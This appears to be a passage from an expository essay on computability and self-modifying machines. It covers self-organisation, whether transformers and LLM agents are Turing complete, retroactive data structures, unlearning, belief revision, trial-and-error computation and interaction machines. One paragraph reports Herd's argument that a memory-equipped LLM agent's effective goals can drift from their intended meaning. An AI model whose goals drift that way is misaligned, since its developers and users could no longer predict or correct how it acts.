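The last possibility is to count the source of the input as part of the system. The state is then the pair (s, a), and one fixed rule governs how the pair changes, as in the first case.

The two papers are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. According to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the earlier paper used the same definition of organisation as the later one and explained how organisation can appear to change. This happens when some of a system's variables are step functions, which hold one value for a while and then jump to another. The other variables follow one rule until a jump and a different rule after it.

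The three-state robot has a variable of this kind. We can describe its state as a direction and a latch. While the latch is open, a signal reverses the direction. The latch closes when a signal arrives while the robot is heading for B, and after that signals have no effect. Someone who studied only the direction would find that the robot's organisation had changed, even though a single rule governs the direction and latch together throughout. Closing the latch has the same effect as editing the entry in the two-state robot's table.

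Ashby's example was the homeostat, a machine with a few essential variables that had to stay within a safe range. Jeffrey Goldstein explains in his introduction to a reprint of Ashby's 1962 paper that the homeostat had two levels. When conditions pushed the variables out of range, the upper level changed the lower level's organisation by resetting its connections at random. The homeostat survived only if the new connections worked.

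The two parts of such a combined machine can act on each other. The robot's latch closes only if the direction is B, and in the homeostat, trouble among the essential variables sets off the upper level. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, therefore oversimplifies in inferring that such a machine is only ever partly self-organising because one part always drives the change in the other. Berrisford also reports a reader's suggestion that a Turing machine could organise itself, and asks in reply whether it can change its predefined rules or invent new ones. A Turing machine can change or add rules in a coded table on its tape, but it cannot change or add to its own transition function.

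Goldstein says that Ashby meant his argument to cover living organisms as well as machines. Taken strictly, then, the argument does not distinguish the violinist from a robot. According to the notebook page, most people who speak of self-organisation probably do not mean a change in the rule for the whole system. People who say that the violinist changed her goals are presumably talking about one part of her, just as someone might say that a new rule governed the robot's direction once the latch closed.

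### Language models and external memory

Where we draw the boundary of a system can also affect how much it can compute. Suppose a robot with finitely many states can drop pebbles on an endless path, pick them up again and detect whether there is one where it stands. The robot's own rule table is still finite, but the path can serve as a Turing machine's tape, with the robot as the head, so together they can compute whatever a Turing machine can.

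Language models, programs that produce text one piece (a "token") at a time, raise the same question. A model's context window is the stretch of recent text it can take into account. Viriyasuthee (2026) proves in *Computability of Agentic Systems* that a model with a finite context window is equivalent to a finite-state machine, provided it always gives the same output for the same context. The window can hold only finitely many different texts, so each possible text can count as a state. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill the window, so such a model could change goals a great many times without coming close to using all its states.

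*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit without capping the length of the input. It studies the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its first theorem is that no single transformer that rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits is Turing complete, meaning able to reproduce the output of any Turing machine on inputs of every length. For example, such a transformer cannot do all arithmetic correctly. In the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, every extra term changes the answer, but in a long enough sum the network's position codes start to repeat and some of its weights round down to zero.

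Earlier results often showed that for each Turing machine and each limit on length there is a suitable transformer. Likewise, the vote-counting robot can be represented by a finite machine for any given limit, but no single finite machine works for all of them. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have proved transformers of constant size Turing complete under suitable assumptions, so whether transformers count as Turing complete depends on how one idealises the network.

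They then prove that an agent built from such transformers is Turing complete if it has a memory and a few simple tools. In each cycle, one transformer reads the memory and decides whether to stop. If it doesn't stop, another transformer works out the Turing machine's next step, and a tool writes the result to memory. The agent's total time grows in proportion to the sum of the Turing machine's running time and the input length, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the machine's rule table. Interpreting a rule table written on a tape slows a computation in much the same way.

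Qiao and colleagues also tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations each. The model GLM4.5-air got 72.92% right when it answered in one go, and 83.38% when it worked as an agent, doing one operation at a time and storing each result. On short expressions the agent was sometimes no better or worse, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. The experiment covered one kind of task and three models, so the theorem depends on its proof rather than these results.

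In Viriyasuthee's own agent design, memory is a graph, a network of linked nodes that each have a goal and a response. At each step, a fixed function reads one node, the focus, and a limited number of its neighbours. It can then create a new node, or write a response and move the focus to a neighbour, or stop. The function keeps no information between steps, but the function and graph together are Turing complete. When the design simulates a Turing machine, the nodes form a line, and each stores a symbol, a control state and a direction.

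A node's goal never changes once the node exists. The agent takes up a new goal by creating a node for it and moving the focus there, so the goal it is working towards can change at every step. The agent can, however, go back and overwrite its earlier responses.

Viriyasuthee notes that overwriting is often undesirable because it destroys the record of which action caused what. He therefore considers a restricted version in which the agent breaks a task into subtasks, finishes each one before returning to the task above it, and never rewrites a past response. He classifies ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools, as this kind of agent. If each task can have only a limited number of subtasks, the agent is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, a finite machine with a stack of notes from which it can read and remove only the top one.

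The vote-counting robot needs only a stack, where it can add a note when the lead grows and remove one when it shrinks. A robot that chooses among three places in the same way needs more than one running count, which a single stack can't keep. The agent can still have the full power of a Turing machine without overwriting anything if it can look up its earlier nodes by label and never runs out of labels.

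## Can a machine revise its memory of the past?

An agent that overwrites its old notes changes its record of the past, but that is only one way to revise an earlier state. Suppose a machine controls the gate of a house. On Monday a stranger arrives, and the machine classes him as a friend, stores the word "friend" and opens the gate. By Friday it has evidence that he was a foe. "Revising Monday's state" could now mean any of three things:

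- changing the stored record, so that Monday's entry reads "foe";
- changing a belief about what happened, so that the machine treats Monday's visitor as a probable foe;
- changing what did happen, so that the gate stayed shut on Monday.

A machine's stored record can be changed independently of its beliefs. An intruder could falsify Monday's entry about the stranger without supplying any evidence about him. The machine could also change its belief about him on Friday and keep Monday's entry, which still accurately records how it classed him then.

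No system can do the third, which is to change what happened. On Monday the machine was in a certain configuration and the gate opened, and nothing that happens on Friday changes either fact. People can't do it either, so this inability doesn't distinguish a machine from the violinist.

The past did not change in her case either. The afternoons she gave to younger students became the beginning of her real work only years later, but that description covers both the afternoons and what followed them. Similarly, a tennis match becomes a player's last when she never plays another, although the match itself does not change.

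### What the machine must have kept

Suppose that before any message arrives, the stranger is equally likely to be a friend or a foe. On Monday he sends a message that a friend would send with probability 0.8 and a foe with probability 0.4. On Friday a second message arrives, which has probability 0.1 if he is a friend and 0.6 if he is a foe. Assume the two messages are independent once we know whether he is a friend or a foe.

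Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the odds of friend to foe by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

| After | Ratio | Odds, friend to foe | Probability of friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| Monday's message | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 | 2 : 1 | 0.67 |
| Friday's message | 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6 | 1 : 3 | 0.25 |

The machine has reversed its view of Monday's visitor, but it followed the same updating rule both times.

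The machine could not have done this if it had stored only the verdict "friend". If Monday's message had been stronger evidence, with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds on Monday would have been 9 to 1 and the verdict would still have been "friend". After the same message on Friday, the odds would have been 3 to 2 and the probability of a friend 0.6. So the machine should change its verdict in the original case and keep it in this one. If it has stored only "friend", it does the same thing in both cases and gets one of them wrong.

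Storing the odds solves that problem, but it isn't enough to let the machine retract a message. Suppose the machine learns on Saturday that somebody else sent Monday's message, so it was no evidence about the stranger. The machine should now divide the odds of 1 to 3 by Monday's ratio of 2, which gives 1 to 6, a probability of 0.14. But the same odds could have come from a first ratio of 9 and a second of 1/27, and then the correct result would be 1 to 27. To retract a message, the machine also needs a record of how much that message changed the odds.

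A machine whose state is its whole input history can always work out the right revision, though it may have to reprocess all of that history. Computer scientists have studied how much of this work can be avoided.

### Inserting and deleting past operations

A data structure stores information and provides operations for updating and querying it. Ordinary data structures keep only their current state. *Retroactive Monotonic Priority Queues via Range Searching* (2025) points out that deleting an element from one erases all the information about that element.

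*Retroactive Data Structures*, by Demaine, Iacono and Langerman, introduced data structures that keep an editable timeline of past updates. The user can insert or delete an update at an earlier time, and the structure carries the effects forward to the present. It is partially retroactive if the user can query only its present state, and fully retroactive if the user can also query its state at any past time.

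One of their examples shows how, without this, each correction can change one entry but leave its consequences in place. A customer with two charge cards from the same company pays the wrong account, and the company agrees to move the payment. The next month, the company charges her a late fee on the other account. It removes the fee when she calls, but the month after that, her bill includes interest on the removed fee.

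Inserting one event into the past can change the outcome of every later step. Suppose an agent that always does the most urgent task on its list has done tasks 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. Someone now inserts a still more urgent task 0 at the start of the timeline. In the revised history, the agent does tasks 0, 1, 2 and 3, and task 4 is still waiting, although the agent actually did task 4 and never did task 0.

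A retroactive structure therefore computes what its present state would be if the past updates had been different. This can bring the record closer to the truth. In another of Demaine and colleagues' examples, a weather station's sensor is found to have been faulty, so its readings are removed from the timeline, which changes the averages and record highs. Revision can also make the record false, as when the government in Orwell's *1984*, which they also mention, rewrites old newspapers.

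The simplest method is rollback, in which the structure undoes every update back to the time in question, makes the change and redoes the later updates. If r updates have happened since that time and each takes at most T steps, the change takes at most about r × T steps.

Some structures need much less work because the order of their updates never matters and every update has an opposite that cancels it. They can make the change in the present without significant extra computation. The gate machine's odds meet both conditions, as long as no message has a likelihood of zero, because multiplication gives the same result in any order and division undoes it. The machine kept the ratio for Monday's message, so it can remove that ratio with one division, however many messages have come since.

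Demaine and colleagues also designed efficient versions of several common structures in which order does matter. In the table, m is the number of updates on the timeline, and O(log m) means that the time grows at most in proportion to log m. The last column leaves out constant factors.

| Structure | Partially retroactive | Fully retroactive | Fully retroactive, a million updates |
|---|---|---|---|
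| Queue (first in, first out) | O(1) | O(log m) | 20 |
| Dictionary that finds the next larger entry | O(log m) | O(log² m) | 400 |
| Priority queue (most urgent first) | O(log m) | O(√m log m) | 20,000 |

*Polylogarithmic Fully Retroactive Priority Queues via Hierarchical Checkpointing* (2015) lowers the bound for priority queues to a power of log m.

Some structures have no such shortcut. Demaine and colleagues prove this with a structure that stores two numbers, X and Y, both 0 at first. Its updates add a constant to X, add a constant to Y, or multiply Y by X. Suppose the updates are, in order, add 3 to Y, multiply Y by X, add 5 to Y, multiply Y by X, and add 2 to Y. Since X is 0, each multiplication resets Y to 0, and Y ends as 2. Inserting "add 10 to X" at the beginning changes the successive values of Y to 3, 30, 35, 350 and finally 352, which is 3 × 10² + 5 × 10 + 2.

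The insertion makes the structure evaluate a polynomial at 10, and a longer timeline gives a longer polynomial. In several standard models of computation, evaluating a polynomial takes a number of steps proportional to its length, regardless of any earlier preparation, so no method does essentially better than rollback on this structure. For models closer to real computers, Demaine and colleagues proved only a weaker lower bound of roughly √r steps.

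Chung, Demaine and colleagues (2022) closed most of that gap in *Lower Bounds on Retroactive Data Structures*, assuming any one of three unproved conjectures that are common in the field. One of these is that no method can determine in much fewer than n² steps whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. If any one of the conjectures is true, there is a problem for which even a partially retroactive structure needs nearly m times as long per operation as an ordinary one.

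Chung and colleagues also apply the result to time travel like that in *Back to the Future*, where someone changes the past and jumps straight to the altered present. If the universe runs like an ordinary computer, working out that present would take roughly as much computation as the universe originally needed to get there. They note separately that such time travel is inconsistent with known physics.

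### Answers already given

Even after a machine completely revises its history, it may already have acted on the old version. Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, show why this matters for machine unlearning, the removal of particular training data's influence from a trained model. They call an algorithm retroactive if any two histories that leave the same surviving data from some moment on also produce the same answers from then on, or the same probabilities of answers if the algorithm uses chance.

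In one of their examples, a program counts the items in a database. One item arrives at step 1 and two more at step 2, and someone deletes one of those two at step 3 and the other at step 5. The correct counts over six steps are 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1. If the two later items had never existed, the count would have been 1 at every step. The two sequences agree from step 5 on, as the definition requires.

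But anyone who saw the 3 at step 2 knows there were once more items. Comparing answers from before and after a deletion can reveal more about the deleted item than leaving it in place would. Kaplan and colleagues therefore add a separate privacy requirement that limits what the whole sequence of answers reveals.

The violinist also differs from a retroactive algorithm, whose later answers contain no trace of the deleted history. She remembers that she once resented those afternoons, and that memory is part of her new view of them. To represent her, a machine would need to keep both its current account of the past and its earlier accounts, which it can do on one tape.

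### Keeping the reasons for a belief

Most beliefs do not come as a list of likelihood ratios. The gate machine might infer from "the stranger is a friend" that it can leave the gate unlocked and that there will be a guest at dinner. When it gives up the first belief, it has to decide whether to keep the other two.

Reason maintenance systems, also known as truth maintenance systems, handle this by storing each belief with its reasons. The computer scientist Jon Doyle developed one in 1979. When a belief changes, the system uses the stored reasons to find which other beliefs are affected. When it drops "friend", it also drops the belief that the gate should be left unlocked if "friend" was the only reason for it. If the owner's sister is also coming to dinner, the system keeps the belief that there will be a guest, because that belief still has another reason.

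A reason can also depend on the absence of another belief, as in "treat a caller as a friend unless there is a report against him". When a report arrives, the system withdraws the belief that the caller is a friend, along with any beliefs supported only by it. If the report turns out to be mistaken, the system restores them.

A rival approach is to change as few beliefs as possible, regardless of where they came from. An agent that does this might learn that the stranger was a foe and still believe that it can leave the gate unlocked, as long as none of its other beliefs contradicts this. The agent doesn't have to record its reasons, but it can keep beliefs after losing its only reason for them.

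Doyle stresses that reason maintenance applies to all sorts of mental structures, including goals. A system can store a reason for the goal "Lay a place for the stranger" and drop the goal when the reason fails. Doyle's *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980) proposes a program that treats its own reasoning as a kind of action. The program represents its beliefs, desires, intentions and skills in a single language, so it can reason about changing any of them as it would about anything else. A chapter on deliberate changes of mental life also covers values.

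Doyle explains in a footnote that "the program" is shorthand for the machine that results when a computer running LISP follows the program text. All of the program's self-description runs on a LISP interpreter, so its self-modification is the partial kind that Kampis thought easy.

Doyle (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, gives a more mathematical account. An agent's history is a sequence of internal states,

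…, Sₜ₋₁, Sₜ, Sₜ₊₁, …

and each state is a set of beliefs, desires and intentions. The agent may change any of these from one state to the next. Doyle remarks that this is unconventional in philosophy and economics, which usually treat an agent's beliefs and preferences as fixed or slow to change. He thinks that people choose their tastes as well as their actions. Many people read about films partly to find out whether those they identify with like a film, and hence whether they should like it too.

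In this notation, a revision cannot change a past state. If the agent decides at time 5 that it was wrong at time 1, the new belief belongs to S₆, and S₁ still contains the old one. S₆ can include a belief about S₁, regret about it, or an intention to make up for it.

The same mechanism may apply to agents built on language models. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that such an agent's effective goals can shift as it accumulates memories, even if its weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. Suppose an agent that aims to be helpful to people concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and stores that conclusion. The aim still has the same wording, but the agent will now act on it very differently. Herd compares this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

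Herd argues that this could happen but does not report a measurement. When he wrote, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning in this way, though he thought researchers could already test the idea with existing memory systems. One of the systems he discusses, fine-tuning, alters the weights. The others store text outside the network or manage what goes into its context window.

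### Answers that a machine may take back

A machine that may revise its answers can eventually give the right answer to whether a given program p ever halts, which is impossible in general for a machine that must answer only once. Let f(p, t) be 1 if p halts within t steps and 0 otherwise. A Turing machine can compute f(p, t) by running p for t steps. It does this for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, printing "no" whenever the value is 0 and "yes" whenever it is 1.

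If p halts at step 5,000, the machine prints "no" 4,999 times and "yes" from then on. If p never halts, the machine prints "no" for ever. So for any p, the machine changes its answer at most once and ends up with the right one. But its output doesn't show whether a "no" is final. Even after the machine has printed "no" a million times, p may be about to halt or may run for ever.

Two papers in the same 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* developed this idea. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem in the limit if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked how the notion of a decision procedure changes if the procedure may revise its answer any finite number of times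 and we need not be able to tell which answer is final.

He called such procedures "empirical". Someone who always accepts the latest answer will make a finite number of mistakes and then always be right, but will never be sure of having reached that point.

Some questions require a machine to change its answer more than once. To find out whether program p halts while program q runs forever, a machine can start with "no", switch to "yes" if p halts while q is still running, and switch back to "no" permanently if q later halts. Putnam proved that a machine can answer a question within a fixed number of changes exactly when the question can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from questions like the halting problem, where a machine can confirm every "yes" in finite time.

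With no such limit, a machine can settle by trial and error exactly the questions that a Turing machine could decide with an oracle for the halting problem, an outside source of correct answers about whether a given program halts on a given input. Trial and error still cannot settle some questions, such as whether a program halts on every possible input.

This does not contradict the theorem that no Turing machine solves the halting problem. The guessing machine is an ordinary Turing machine with a fixed table, and each guess is computable, but we cannot compute how long to wait for its final guess. If we could, we would be able to decide whether any given program halts by running the machine for that long and reading off its answer.

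The difference matters to an agent that has to act. A machine that can revise its answers still can't control the robot whose direction at each tick depends on whether a program halts. It would have to move the robot based on its latest guess, and by the time it corrected a wrong guess, the robot would already have moved the wrong way.

In *Super-recursive Algorithms* (2005), the mathematician Mark Burgin argued that machines of this kind refute the Church–Turing thesis. His inductive Turing machines follow rule tables as usual but need not halt, and their result is the output that eventually stops changing. He reasoned that these and similar procedures are algorithms and that they compute functions no Turing machine can compute.

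The logician Martin Davis replied in 2006 that the mathematics had been well understood for decades, but he disputed the claim that such machines compute these functions. He argued that a result is useful only if we can at least recognise it as the one we were looking for. A clerk who followed the halting procedure with paper and pencil would have the right answer after finitely many steps, but in some cases she would never know that it was final.

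Davis has the stronger argument. The Church–Turing thesis is about effective methods, which finish with a result, and Burgin's counterexample depends on using "algorithm" for procedures that need never finish. This wider definition does suit many agents, which have to act on their best current view before they can be certain. A machine at the gate might revise its verdict on the stranger any number of times, with no way to tell whether the latest one is final. But whether it opens the gate on a given day depends only on its verdict so far, which an ordinary Turing machine can compute.

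## Does open-ended input take an agent beyond Turing machines?

Nobody can list in advance everything a machine at a gate will be told. In *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms*, the computer scientist Peter Wegner (1997) argued that such open-ended input puts the machine beyond Turing's model. A Turing machine accepts no outside input while it computes, he wrote, whereas someone driving home has to respond to traffic on the way. He added input and output actions to a Turing machine, called the result an interaction machine, and claimed that no Turing machine can reproduce its behaviour.

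### The case for interaction

One of Wegner's examples is a bank account. The balance depends on earlier deposits and withdrawals, which can't be predicted or controlled from within the operation "report the balance", so he concludes that the operation is not an algorithm. He is right that the request alone doesn't determine the answer, but the history of transactions does. A machine that adds or subtracts each amount as it arrives can always report the balance.

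He also argues more formally that no finite tape can hold the input stream, because an adversary can always extend whatever is on the tape. But an interactive machine only has to respond to each finite history, so it doesn't need the whole stream. Even if an adversary watches the vote-counting robot and chooses every signal to cause it as much trouble as possible, the robot still needs only its tally.

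Wegner also points out that the infinite sequences of inputs can't all be put into a numbered list. He infers that interaction machines are incomplete, much as Gödel showed formal arithmetic to be. But even the three-state robot, with only two possible inputs, has more infinite input sequences than a numbered list could contain, and its six-entry table covers all of them.

An "interactive identity machine" immediately outputs each input it receives. Someone who knows nothing about chess can act as one by playing two masters at once and copying each one's moves on the other's board. They will either win one game and lose the other or draw both. According to Wegner, such a machine has richer behaviour than any Turing machine because it can mimic whatever its environment does.

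Suppose a machine follows a simple policy of repeating its last input. If someone fed it the correct answers to the halting problem, one program after another, it would print a sequence that no Turing machine could produce unaided. Behavioural representation concerns the agent's policy, which can be computable even when its outputs over one particular life are not.

### The persistent Turing machine

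The computer scientist Dina Goldin turned the idea of an interaction machine into an exact model, the persistent Turing machine. She presented it with Wegner in a 1998 report (Goldin and Wegner (1998), in *Persistence as a Form of Interaction*) and later developed its theory in Goldin, Smolka and colleagues' *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004). The machine has an input tape that it can only read, an output tape that it can only write on, and a work tape for both. It operates in large steps called macrosteps:

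1. The environment puts a word on the input tape.
2. The machine runs like an ordinary Turing machine, using the input and whatever is on its work tape, until it halts.
3. The environment takes the word on the output tape as the reply.
4. The machine starts again with a new input and a blank output tape, but the work tape keeps its contents.

Erkens's *The Turing machine model extended with interaction* gives the example of a small machine that counts all the a's it has ever received and prints 0 if the total is odd and 1 if it is even. The machine then adds the new input to its work tape, followed by the mark #.

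| Macrostep | Work tape before | Input | Total a's | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | aaa | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | aaa# | aaa | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | aaa#aaa# | aaa | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | aaa#aaa#aaa# | aaa | 12 | 1 |

The machine gives different answers to the same input because its work tape keeps its contents between replies. If the machine erased that tape after every reply, it would print 0 each time.

Goldin and Wegner claim that persistent machines are more expressive than Turing machines, where expressiveness is a matter of observable behaviour. If "Turing machine" means one that starts afresh for every input, they are right, because no function from single inputs to outputs gives 0 for aaa and then 1 for aaa. But each macrostep is an ordinary Turing-machine computation. It takes the input and the old work tape, and produces the output and the new work tape:

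f(input, old work tape) = (output, new work tape)

The function f never changes. Erkens explains that there is even a universal persistent machine, which receives the code of any other persistent machine in its first macrostep and then imitates that machine.

### Which disagreements are about computing?

Michael Prasse and Peter Rittgen replied to Wegner in *Why Church's Thesis Still Holds* (1998), concluding that "interaction machines cannot compute non-recursive [uncomputable] functions, so Church's thesis still holds" (quoted in Ammon, *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009). This is correct, since any interactive machine that finishes every reply has a computable policy.

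A second disagreement concerns the word "computation". Wegner says that Church's thesis fails once the intuitive notion of computing includes interaction. Paul Cockshott and Greg Michaelson contested such claims in a 2007 reply (*Are There New Models of Computation*), noting that Church defined effective calculability as a class of functions over the positive integers. We can reasonably call what an airline's booking system does computation, but this broadens the word's meaning without changing Church's thesis.

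Wegner has a point about the choice of model, since a bank, for example, needs a machine that remembers earlier inputs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, dismisses the objection from interactivity as a simple misunderstanding. *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, criticizes all of Wegner's arguments but says they contain a good idea. The notes are fairer, although a Turing machine that keeps its tape between inputs answers the objection.

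Wegner also appeals to oracles, which Turing introduced in 1939, saying little about them except that they could not be machines. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can solve problems that no Turing machine can. But this supports Wegner's argument only if the environment supplies uncomputable information, and open-ended input need not do so. Wegner calls an ant's path across a beach "nonalgorithmic" because the beach is so irregular, but a short program can compute the digits of π, which are also irregular.

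### Upgrades that no program generates

The machine itself could be open-ended, like its inputs, if engineers keep replacing it. A bank can't easily switch off its computers for a year, so it changes their hardware and software while they run and carries the accounts over. The computer scientists Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann studied such evolving systems around 2000.

A simple version of their model has an infinite sequence of finite-state machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mₜ runs at tick t and inherits the information stored in the previous machine's state. The sequence need not be one that an algorithm could generate.

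The theorem states that such systems are equal in power to interactive Turing machines with "advice", a restricted kind of oracle. At time step t, the machine may consult a finite string f(t), which depends on t but not on the inputs.

To express the upgrades as advice, let f(t) be a description of Mₜ. A single interactive machine with a fixed transition function can then fetch the latest description at every tick and use it to simulate Mₜ on the stored state.

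Conversely, a sequence of finite tables can reproduce the run of a machine with advice. In its first t steps, the machine can visit only finitely many tape squares and consult only finitely many pieces of advice, so a large enough finite table Mₜ can reproduce those steps. At the next tick, a larger table replaces Mₜ.

Such systems can do things that no interactive Turing machine without advice can. For example, the robot whose direction at each tick depends on whether a program halts needs one bit of advice per tick. It can also be described as a series of upgrades, in which M₁ contains the correct direction for tick 1, M₂ contains the directions for ticks 1 and 2, and so on. Each machine needs only a finite lookup table, but no program can generate the whole series.

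The theorem doesn't show that real upgrades form an uncomputable series. If a program generates the upgrades, one ordinary interactive machine can run that program as upgrades are needed and replace the whole series of machines. The same is true if engineers choose each upgrade by a computable rule in response to complaints, since the complaints are then inputs. A bank goes beyond Turing machines only if its series of upgrades is uncomputable, and no finite record of the upgrades could show that it is.

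### Weights with endless digits

The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann reached a similar result for neural networks in *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit* (1995). She studied recurrent networks, whose units feed their outputs back into one another through weighted connections. She and Eduardo Sontag had shown that networks with rational weights, which are ratios of whole numbers, can compute what Turing machines can. Networks whose weights can be any real numbers can also compute functions that no Turing machine can.

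A single weight can act as an endless supply of advice. Take the number

w = 0.b₁b₂b₃…

in binary, where bₜ is 1 if the t-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Doubling w moves b₁ in front of the point. The machine reads it, removes it and doubles again to get b₂. After t doublings it knows whether the t-th program halts. Siegelmann's networks use a more robust coding, but they extract information from the weight in much the same way.

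This assumes that the weight has infinitely many exact digits, that these digits form an uncomputable sequence, and that the network can respond to any digit, however far along it is. If a computer stores w to 50 binary places, the procedure works for the first 50 programs and gives only zeros after that. If the digits are computable, a Turing machine can calculate them whenever the network needs them. The logician Martin Davis objected in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that the uncomputable output merely reflects an uncomputable input. The mathematics is still correct, but his objection means the network has not created the extra power by itself.

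Jérémie Cabessa and Siegelmann later removed the need for real-valued weights in *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014). The weights in their networks can change over time while always remaining rational. If the changes may follow any pattern, including patterns that no algorithm generates, the networks are as powerful as those with fixed real weights. The uncomputable information comes from the series of changes, as in a line of upgrades. A network that adjusts its rational weights by a programmed learning rule, using computable data, doesn't gain this power.

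### Machines that change through use

Kurt Ammon claims that some systems escape Turing's model by changing their own descriptions as they interact with their surroundings. His argument starts from a theorem that no Turing machine can list all the computable functions on the natural numbers, meaning those that give a value for every number. Suppose a machine M lists f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

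The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 is computable, but it differs from every function fₖ on M's list at n = k. If M lists the functions fₖ(n) = k × n, for example, then g(n) = n² + 1.

The proof is sound. Ammon then imagines a system C that can reason in this way about any M it encounters, and concludes that no Turing machine specified in advance can model C. But the step from M to g is mechanical, as he acknowledges. One fixed machine can take M's rule table as input and write a program for g. That machine can't list every computable function, and Ammon gives no reason to think that C can.

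The step also works only if every function on M's list has a value for every input. If f₇ runs for ever on 7, g has no value at 7. A system that could always tell which programs halt on every input would surpass every Turing machine, but Ammon says his systems can get this wrong.

Ammon calls a system "creative" if it can determine values of an uncomputable function for given arguments. For any single argument, some Turing machine gives the right value. If one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them is right about whether the 5,000th program halts. But no Turing machine can choose correctly between them for every program. Ammon himself says that his work does not refute Church's thesis.

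Rasoul Ramezanian (2019), in *A Formal Axiomatization of Computation*, proposes "persistently evolutionary" Turing machines, which can add and remove their own states and transitions as they process inputs. Once such a machine has answered an input, it must always give the same answer to that input, but the answer can depend on the order in which inputs arrive. A simple process of this kind gives each new number the next free rank. If it receives 7, 9, 1 and 11 in that order, it assigns them ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, but if 9 had come first, 9 would have kept rank 1.

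His main example is an automaton that accepts or rejects strings of 0s and 1s. It starts with one state and no transitions. When it can't read a string to the end, it adds the missing states and accepts the string. When it reads the whole string but ends in a non-accepting state, it checks whether one more symbol would lead to an accepting state. If so, it rejects the string. Otherwise, it makes the current state accepting.

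Suppose the automaton's first input is 101. It builds three new states, makes the last one accepting, and accepts. If the next input is 10, it stops one symbol short of the accepting state, so it rejects 10 from then on. If 10 comes first and 101 second, it accepts both strings.

A machine with fixed rules can do the same thing by keeping a list of accepted strings on its tape. When it receives a string x:

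- if x is on the list, it accepts x;
- otherwise, if x0 or x1 is on the list, it rejects x;
- otherwise, it adds x to the list and accepts x.

Here x0 and x1 are the string x followed by 0 and by 1. In the evolving automaton, each state corresponds to the string that leads to it, so the list contains exactly the strings that lead to accepting states. The two machines therefore produce the same answers for every input sequence, and neither does anything uncomputable.

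The order in which a machine receives its inputs can carry uncomputable information. For example, the third program could be assigned the strings 1110 and 11100, the fourth 11110 and 111100, and so on. If a program halts, someone presents its longer string first, which makes the machine reject the shorter one. If the program never halts, they present the shorter string first, and the machine accepts it. The machine's response to each shorter string then shows whether the corresponding program halts, but whoever chose the order must already have known this.

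Ramezanian calls this freedom over the order "free will" and relies on it to argue that P ≠ NP in a model of computation that includes the automaton. Whether the problem classes P and NP are the same is a famous open question about ordinary computation. His argument does not settle that question, because it concerns sets of strings that don't depend on who asks about them, while in his model the right answer to a problem can depend on what somebody asked earlier. His proposal to count evolving machines as "effectively computable" also extends the usual meaning of that term.

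### What an agent generates and what others tell it

In all these cases, any uncomputable output depends on uncomputable information from another source. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a general way to track this dependence. Lu acknowledges that the results mostly combine classical theorems, but they apply directly to agents that rewrite themselves.

Let A be a set of numbers that stands for an agent's basic source of answers. The agent can ask whether any given number is in A. A decision task D is also a set of numbers, and the agent has to determine which numbers belong to it. Lu writes D ≤ᴛ A if some Turing machine with A as its oracle decides D, halting with the right answer every time, and collects all such tasks in a class:

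C(A) = {D : D ≤ᴛ A}

If A is computable, C(A) contains just the tasks that ordinary Turing machines can decide.

The agent's whole changeable state sₜ can include its problem-solving program, memory, stored data, training method, means of evaluating itself, and the program that makes improvements. A rule T, computable with the help of A, takes each state to the next:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ)

The first main theorem is that if such a process always halts with the right answer to D, then D is in C(A). In the proof, as in the reduction of self-editing tables to fixed ones, a single machine with access to A carries out the process step by step. Even if the agent replaces its improver and the new improver then replaces itself, any number of times, the process still solves only problems in C(A).

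A second theorem adds another source of answers, E, such as a teacher or the internet. Let A ⊕ E be the source that answers questions about both A and E. If the entire process is computable from A ⊕ E, then every task it decides is in C(A ⊕ E). If E is already computable from A, adding it doesn't let the agent decide any new tasks, although it may make the agent much faster.

Lu gives the example of an agent that only forwards questions to E. If E can't be computed from A, connecting E lets the agent decide a new task without any change to its own program, because E supplies the answers. Wegner's identity machine works the same way.

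Advice can take an agent beyond Turing machines only if it is endless, because a program can include any finite string. A file with the answers for the first million programs, for example, doesn't solve the halting problem. Each message in an endless series can be trivial. Lu imagines a series of sources, each of which always outputs "yes" or always outputs "no". Each source is computable, but the sequence of their answers may not be. An endless series of upgrades can exceed ordinary machines for the same reason.

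To prove that a successor with source B has gone beyond A, one must show that B keeps everything A provided and that some task D is in C(B) but not in C(A). This second condition means that every possible program with access to A must fail at D, not just the old agent.

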